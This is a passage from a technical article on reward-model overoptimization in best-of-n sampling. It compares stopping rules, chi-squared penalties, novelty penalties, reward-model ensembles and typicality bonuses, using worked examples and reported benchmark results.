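| 4 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.882 |
| 32 | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.367 |

With up to eight samples, the two scorers differ by less than 0.01, and a pilot would need thousands of labels to tell them apart. The curve with exploits peaks at about 32 samples.

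One kind of pilot needs no labels for the prompt in question. When a verifier either passes or fails each answer, the operator can count how many attempts it takes to get a pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that if a model keeps failing and then produces a passing answer, that answer is more likely to be a false positive. Let b be the share of incorrect answers that pass, and suppose every correct answer passes. If a share w of all answers to the prompt pass, the probability that a passing answer is wrong is

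$$\frac{b\,(1-w)}{w\,(1-b)}$$

With b = 2%, this probability is 2% when half of the answers to a prompt pass, 49% when one in 25 passes, and 100% when one in 50 passes. An operator could therefore give up on a prompt when its pass rate is close to b. This rule assumes that b is known and similar for all prompts, but weak tests for one programming task could make its b far higher than the average.

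### Disagreement between scorers

An operator with a second reward model can use it to score the outputs that the first one picks. If the second model's average score starts to fall as n grows while the first model's keeps rising, at least one of them is wrong about the new picks. The operator can stop there, or get true labels for a few of the outputs the models score differently. The second model is used only to decide when to stop, unlike in methods that combine several models' scores to choose the output.

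As with a judge model, comparing the two scorers doesn't reveal errors they share. Disagreement can also be a false alarm, for example when the second model is too weak to recognize the better answers that the first one finds.

A second scorer may miss the verifier's errors on hard prompts, where an operator is most likely to keep sampling. *Mining or Synthesis?* examined prompts on which smaller samples had all failed, and grouped them by the number of samples needed for the verifier to pass at least one answer and fail at least one. Human experts and language model judges then rechecked randomly chosen passing answers. The verifier's false-positive rate rose with the number of samples needed, and the language model judges underestimated that rate.

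Calling the same scorer again is weaker still, because a consistent bias toward long answers will affect every call. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this by modelling the correlation between repeated verifier calls when it chooses how many samples and calls to use. It still needs true scores, because it first measures the verifier's errors.

### Stopping when another sample costs too much

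Another family of rules stops sampling when the next output isn't worth the compute it would take. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) treat sampling as the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Each box contains a random prize and costs money to open. The player can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. In sampling, each box is an output, the prize is its proxy reward r, and the fee c for opening the box is the compute needed to generate and score the output.

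If the best score so far is v, another draw raises it by max(r − v, 0) on average. The player should stop when that average gain is no larger than the cost, so the threshold v solves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(r-v,\,0)\right] = c$$

Looking one draw ahead is enough to decide when to stop. The best score so far can only rise, so the expected gain from another draw can only shrink. If the next draw isn't worth the compute, no later draw will be.

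For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is (1 − v)²/2. With a penalty of 0.005 per draw, the threshold is 0.9. One output in ten reaches it, so the rule takes ten draws on average, and the accepted output has an average score of 0.95. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to reach the same average. The rule saves nearly half of the computation because its number of draws depends on how soon a good output appears.

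The best threshold depends strongly on how often very high scores occur. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean μ and each draw has cost c, the threshold is μ ln(μ/c) and the average number of draws is μ/c. With the uniform example's mean of 0.5 and cost of 0.005, the rule averages 100 draws instead of ten, because a much higher score is always possible. If the long tail consists of scoring errors, the extra draws are a search for those errors.

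### When the score distribution is unknown

Operators do not know the distribution of scores for a new prompt, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it while sampling. After a minimum number of outputs, their algorithm takes the scores above the median, exponentiates them, and fits an exponential distribution to the result. It uses the fit to compute an upper confidence limit on the threshold v and stops when the best output exceeds that limit. Using the upper limit makes a few unlucky early scores less likely to end sampling too soon. Kalayci and colleagues prove that if rewards are exponentially distributed and the confidence limits hold, the algorithm's expected loss compared with a player who knows the distribution is at most proportional to the mean reward, up to logarithmic factors.

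Raw scores also have different scales on different prompts, so a single cost would mean different things. The algorithm therefore estimates a benchmark score k, the 99th percentile for the prompt, and converts a score r into an acceptance rate:

$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{k}},\ 1\right\}$$

This adapts the Bradley–Terry formula. An output at the benchmark has a rate of 1, one that scores a point lower has 0.54, and one that scores two points lower has 0.24. Scoring above the benchmark does not raise the rate further, which limits the optimization pressure. If the benchmark were known exactly, the rule would never require more than a top-1% output, equivalent to 4.6 nats. But the operator sets this limit by choosing the percentile, and it does not depend on where true quality peaks.

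Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, generating 960 responses for every combination. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15% to 35% fewer generations than best-of-n to reach the same rate, and the saving grew with the target. With equal average computation, it chose a higher-scoring response than best-of-n more than 54% of the time in most settings. In all these comparisons, the reward model that selected the outputs also measured their quality.

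### Taking waiting time into account

Drawing one output at a time saves generations but makes the user wait, since a server could have produced many outputs in parallel. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* allows only two batches. It generates the first batch, measures how long that took, and uses the time to predict how long a second batch would take. If the best output so far is at percentile u, a second batch of N outputs raises the best percentile by an average of

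$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

The policy chooses the N for which this gain exceeds the predicted cost by the most, and stops if the gain doesn't exceed the cost for any N. Suppose the best output so far is at the 90th percentile, each generation has a cost of 0.002, and each second of waiting has a cost of 0.003. If the second batch would take five seconds whatever its size, 15 more outputs would add 0.049 at a cost of 0.045, so the policy continues. If the batch would take ten seconds, the cost of 15 outputs rises to 0.060, and no other batch size has a gain above its cost, so the policy stops. The policy therefore stops at a lower percentile when the server is slow.

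In practice the policy has to estimate u from the first batch, which reduces the saving. Ignoring waiting time, the policy matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations. With exact percentiles it would have saved 25.0%, and drawing one output at a time from a known distribution could save up to 48.75%.

When waiting time counts, the policy's benefit depends on how the server's batch time changes with batch size. In one setting, batch time was proportional to batch size, and a second of waiting was penalized as much as 100 generations. The policy reduced the combined penalty by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured delay. When batches of every size took equally long, neither version reduced the penalty, because a single large batch was already the best choice. These figures use real reward model scores but simulated delays, and quality again means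 the proxy percentile.

### What cheaper sampling does to true quality

Cost-based rules make the same decisions in both opening tasks because they use only proxy scores and costs. The table shows the exact threshold rule applied to each task.

| Cost per draw | Threshold | Average draws | Average proxy score, and true reward if m(u) = u | True reward if m(u) = u − u¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
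| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.04 |

At a cost of 0.005 per draw, the second task's true reward is already below the 0.41 that a single unselected output would give. The rule is working as intended, since it keeps drawing whenever the expected gain in proxy reward exceeds the cost of a draw. But a faster chip or a smaller language model can then lower quality, because reducing the cost per draw raises the threshold and increases the optimization pressure.

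If there were no penalty for drawing more samples, the rule would keep drawing as long as a higher score was possible. But the number of samples that maximizes true quality can be very small. Stroebl and colleagues found that it was at most three, even with no penalty for computation, in a theoretical model with error rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

After setting a separate limit on optimization pressure, an operator can still save computation with a stopping rule based on how much compute each sample takes. If true labels from similar prompts show that quality falls when the rule accepts only the top 5% of outputs but not when it accepts the top 20%, the operator can cap the threshold at the 80th percentile. The rule can then stop earlier when samples take a lot of compute, but it can't raise the threshold above the cap when they take little.

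## Selection rules that discount doubtful scores

A cap on the acceptance threshold keeps optimization pressure from rising as computation gets cheaper. Several selection rules aim to provide the same protection, so that an operator can draw as many samples as the budget allows without losing quality. Some limit how much more likely selection can make any output, which replaces the choice of n, the number of samples, with the choice of another setting. Others lower the scores of outputs that the reward model has probably misjudged. These still require the operator to choose n, usually along with a new setting.

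### A penalty on large increases in probability

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduces an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims at the distribution p that maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \beta\, D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_y \frac{p(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)$$

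The proxy reward r lies between 0 and 1, and a larger β means less optimization pressure. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the factor by which an output becomes more likely, while chi-squared divergence uses the factor itself. Suppose selection raises an output's share from one in 100 million draws to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.13 nats, as in the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, but the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000.

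The penalty also matches the way the paper measures the proxy's errors. If ε is the root-mean-square error over the reference model's outputs, the average error on outputs drawn from p is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

so keeping the divergence small limits how much harm those errors can do.

The best distribution has a simple form:

$$p(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

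Here λ is a cutoff, not an inverse temperature. Outputs that score below it are never selected, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. The cutoff is set so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a model has three equally likely answers with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is 0.25. If all three answers counted, λ would be the average score minus β, or 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The lowest score is below this λ, so the algorithm drops that answer and solves again with the other two, which gives λ = 0.375. Their weights are 0.125/0.25 = 0.5 and 0.625/0.25 = 2.5. Multiplying the weights by each answer's original probability of one third gives final probabilities of 0, 1/6 and 5/6 for the three answers.

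The algorithm draws from this distribution by rejection sampling, accepting an output with probability (r − λ)/(1 − λ). In the example, it accepts the three answers with probabilities of 0%, 20% and 100%, and needs 2.5 draws on average to accept one.

| β | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 1 | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 2.0 |
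| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 1.5 |

The algorithm doesn't know the distribution of scores, so it estimates λ from N samples before the rejection step. No output can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely, however large N is. The tilted distribution with the same β as its temperature allows up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times. At β = 0.05, the limit is 21 for the chi-squared rule and 485 million for the tilted distribution, so the chi-squared rule also needs far fewer draws.

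### What "scaling-monotonic" promises

With C as the coverage coefficient and N large enough compared with 1/β, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

A large β keeps the rule too close to the reference model, while a small one exposes it to the proxy's errors. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to √C·ε. This matches the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant factor. Best-of-n cannot achieve this in general, even with the best n. The number of samples the rule needs grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ for best-of-n.

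The right-hand side does not contain N. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic, meaning that for a fixed β, more computation never pushes quality below the guaranteed level. They note in a footnote that quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above that level. The guarantee is also weak when β is badly chosen. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.002 and the bound, without its constant, is 0.13. A β ten times too large or too small raises it to 0.50. Setting β by this formula requires C and ε, which an operator needs true labels to estimate.

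### Results against best-of-n

Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-n on the same pools of 8,192 answers described earlier. Each method's result is its relative change in GSM8K accuracy from the reference model. The table gives InferenceTimePessimism's result minus best-of-n's, in percentage points.

| Reference model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
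| Phi-3-Mini | +6.5 | +1.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Phi-3-Small | +3.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +16.3 | +3.0 | −1.0 | −10.5 |
| Llama-3-3B | +9.6 | +2.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

The rule helped most with OASST, the weakest reward model. On GSM8K, it did worse than best-of-n in every comparison that used ArmoRM. Across all 44 combinations of reference model, reward model and test, it did better than best-of-n in 28, worse in 15 and the same in one. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.

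The comparison also favours the new rule, because Huang and colleagues report the best β they found but fixed n at 8,192. They found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well. They explain that every answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case. They expect the new rule to have a larger advantage on tasks such as judging whole proofs. A small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

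For a fixed β, accuracy in most runs rose or stayed level as N grew. The rule overoptimized less than best-of-n over a range of β values, but avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning β. Accuracy sometimes dipped when β was small. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a fallback in their experiments, which returned the best-of-n pick when the rejection step accepted nothing.

### The case for plain best-of-n

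Sriraman and Block argue that these results make best-of-n look worse than it is. Their proof that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal, described earlier, measures success by win rate against the reference model, so it does not contradict the theory by Huang and colleagues, which concerns expected true reward.

The argument for using win rate is that nobody observes a numerical true reward for open-ended answers. But win rate ignores how bad a losing answer is. Suppose the reference model's answers are all worth 0, and a selection rule returns an answer worth 1 in 90% of cases and −100 in the rest. Its win rate is 90%, but its average true reward is −9.1. An optimal win rate therefore offers little reassurance to an operator worried about rare, severe failures, such as dangerous medical advice. When answers are simply right or wrong, win rate and average true reward agree.

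The result also weakens when the opponent is another model, such as GPT-4 in a public benchmark. The bound's error term is then multiplied by the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for an answer to the reference model's probability for the same answer. This ratio could be very large for long answers.

Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large, and propose a variant that avoids this. It draws N samples and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the top 100. As N grows, this approaches rejection sampling with a threshold that accepts the top 1/M of outputs. Ignoring constants, the loss in win rate is at most

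$$\mathcal{E}_M + M e + \frac{1}{N}$$

where e is the share of misordered pairs and $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the probability the comparator loses if none of its outputs may be more than M times as likely as under the reference model. More samples only shrink the last term, but the operator now has to choose M.

They also construct cases in which the chi-squared rule, even with its best β, loses many times more win rate than this variant does with its best M, though these cases don't show how often that happens. They expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method in practice when an operator doesn't need quality to hold steady as N grows.

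Neither rule does much to remove the tuning problem, as the following calculation shows. It uses the earlier curve m(u) = u − u¹⁰, in which the very highest-scoring outputs are worthless, and assumes that the scores are percentiles. The table compares the rules at settings that allow the same maximum increase in any output's probability. The last two columns assume unlimited samples.

| Largest increase | β | Best-of-n with that n | Chi-squared rule | Random pick from the top 1/M |
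|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3 times | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 100 times | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A single sample gives 0.41. Both rules do slightly better than best-of-n at their best settings, and both do worse than a single sample when the limit is too loose. Their advantage is that computation and optimization pressure can be set separately. With a suitable β or M, an operator can double N without risking over-optimization, for instance to find an acceptable answer to a harder question.

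### A penalty for unfamiliar outputs

Neither rule has any information about which high scores are wrong. Each treats two outputs with the same proxy reward alike, even if one is an ordinary solution and the other is a strange text that the reward model has never seen. Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared rule too conservative for this reason. Their method, called caution, lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs individually and then applies best-of-n to the corrected scores:

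$$r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = r(y) - \gamma\,\|P(y) - T(y)\|^2$$

T(y) is the list of numbers that the reward model computes for output y at one of its inner layers. P is a smaller network trained to predict those numbers on ordinary outputs from the reference model. It predicts well only on outputs like its training examples, so its squared error indicates how unfamiliar an output is. The weight γ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues rescale each of the two parts to mean zero and variance one before combining them.

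The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning, where a program earns a bonus for visiting situations that it predicts badly, which encourages exploration.

The correction sharply changed some rankings. The long, wrong solution to the laundry problem, which OASST had ranked near the top, fell to 996th out of 1,000. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first.

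Yu and colleagues trained P only on answers to GSM8K training questions, then tested it on three benchmarks with Llama-3.2-3B and OASST. The table shows the best accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Best-of-512, reward model only | Combined score: best n | Combined score: n = 512 | Penalty only: best n | Penalty only: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
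| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the fall and raised the peak by about three points. On BIG-Bench Hard, results with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while those with the penalty alone stayed at 22.1%. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar answer was the best of the three methods on both benchmarks that P had not been trained for. Combining a bad score with a good correction can therefore be worse than dropping the score.

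Formatting probably accounts for part of the improvement, because familiar answers are more likely to end in the format the grader accepts. An operator could get that benefit more directly by rejecting answers in the wrong format before scoring them.

The best weight for the penalty depends on how reliable the reward model is. In a separate GSM8K test, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% when the penalty made up 20% of the combined score, 76.0% at 40%, 80.2% at 60%, 81.0% at 80% and 79.8% with the penalty alone. Any share from 60% upward works well there. To choose the weight on BIG-Bench Hard, though, the operator would have to know that the reward model had become useless, and they can't tell that from the scores alone.

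The predictor's design also affects accuracy. Larger versions of P matched the reward model's inner layer more closely but gave lower accuracy at n = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller versions). Yu and colleagues explain that a better predictor also does well on unusual outputs, so its error no longer distinguishes them. When P predicted the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's inner layer, accuracy was at most 74.9%.

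They also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model where outputs are normally distributed vectors and the true and proxy rewards are both linear. The proxy in this model includes a part that has no effect on the true reward. If that part is independent of the true reward and varies as much, best-of-n obtains 71% of the best attainable reward at every n, as in the earlier example of normal noise. Caution approaches 100% as n grows. But true reward keeps rising in this model even without caution, so the theorem does not explain how caution prevents a decline.

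### Several reward models instead of one

Disagreement between reward models is another sign of a doubtful score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

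Suppose the models give one answer scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7.

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2.00 | −0.68 |

A single mistaken model is enough to make the average prefer the second answer, but the other two rules prefer the first.

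Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats). With the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty, gold reward did not fall anywhere in this range, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong, an error rate meant to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization with those noisy labels. At 12,500 samples, ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones.

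The lowest-score rule has no penalty weight to tune, and results with the variance penalty changed little over a wide range of weights. Using four models worked about as well as using five. These rules come closer than the other methods to removing the need for tuning, but they depend on at least one model giving each bad answer a low score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested that condition with reward models trained on human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet for summaries and helpful dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different outputs first from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared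 a pretraining seed agreed more often, but they also gave inflated scores to the outputs that the others ranked first.

Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles that shared pretraining, and both did better than single models. Separate pretraining requires far more computation. Coste and colleagues instead built their ensemble from five copies of the same pretrained model. Yu and colleagues object that even this is impractical, since organizations typically train only one reward model for each kind of task.

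Neither kind of ensemble eliminated overoptimization. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every model in the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user's question. Language models trained against the ensembles also developed shared faults, such as very short summaries when the reward was for factual accuracy and formulaic answers when it was for helpfulness.

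*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that adding models to an ensemble removes their independent errors, but the result converges to selection by their average reward, which includes any bias they share. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove a shared bias either. Suppose five models all overrate a kind of answer by three points, and their remaining errors are independent and equally large on all answers. The lowest score is then below the average by about the same amount for every answer, so the overrated kind keeps its three-point advantage.

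Preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so each reward model's scores can be offset by a different constant. If one model scores every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest, and taking the lowest score in the ensemble amounts to using that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training term that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. An operator with finished reward models can instead subtract each model's average score over the pool from its individual scores.

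### A bonus for typical answers

The pool itself shows which answers are unusual. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for resembling the other samples:

$$r(y_i) + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y_i, y_j)$$

U measures the similarity of two answers, and η weights the bonus. At η = 0, the rule is best-of-n. As η grows, the rule approaches minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the most central answer in the pool. Translation researchers have long used this method.

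Suppose four of five answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Including each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, the average similarity is 0.78 for each of the four and 0.36 for the fifth. With η = 5, the fifth answer wins only if its score is more than 2.1 points above the highest score among the other four.

Jinnai and colleagues first tried a KL penalty, but in most cases it did not improve on best-of-n. They point out that it treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as unrelated outputs, while a measure of similarity in meaning treats them as nearly the same. They set aside 1,000 prompts from each dataset for development and tested the bonus with up to 128 answers per prompt and three reward models whose rankings correlated with the gold model's at only 0.32 to 0.40. The bonus beat best-of-n in a wide range of settings.

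Jinnai and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Once the embeddings are normalized, the average cosine for one of them is its dot product with the average of them all, so the computation grows only in proportion to N. Yu and colleagues criticize the method because the number of pairs grows with the square of N, but this would matter if a model had to compare every pair.

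A more serious limitation is that typical answers are not always good. If the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time and usually makes the same mistake, the bonus favours the mistake. The bonuses of any two answers also differ by at most 2η, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1. An exploit that the reward model overrates by more than 2η is still selected if it appears in the pool.

### Costs and remaining settings

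Caution, ensembles and the typicality bonus all produce a new score and then apply best-of-n to it. The new score has its own curve m(u), and if that curve falls at the top, too many samples still lower quality. In the earlier model of rare exploits, one output in 200 is worthless but scores highest. If a correction removes 90% of these exploits, one in 2,000 remains. The best n then moves from 14 to about 44, and true reward at 500 samples rises from 0.08 to 0.78, but true reward still falls as n increases past the new best value.

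| Method | Extra computation | Extra data to run it | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | Sorting the scores, and somewhat more samples | None | β |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | Almost none | None | M |
| Caution | A small network to train, and about one more scoring pass per output | Typical prompts, without labels | Penalty weight and n |
| Ensemble, lowest score | Several reward models to train and run | None, since all can share the same comparisons | n and the number of models |
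| Ensemble, variance penalty | The same | The same | Penalty weight, n and the number of models |
| Typicality bonus | One embedding per output | None | Bonus weight and n |

These methods can run without true labels, but choosing their settings well requires them. Using the saved pools described earlier, the operator can recalculate which outputs the rule would select at each candidate setting and average their true rewards. This takes about as many labels as tuning n. Labeling a thousand randomly chosen outputs gives about the same precision as labeling 190 outputs selected by best-of-10, or 100 picked at random from the top tenth.

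As the number of samples grows, best-of-n and any method that applies it to corrected scores select from a part of the ranking where the operator may have few labels. But with the chi-squared rule or a random pick from the top 1/M, the selected part stays almost the same, so the old labels still apply as long as the models and prompts do not change.
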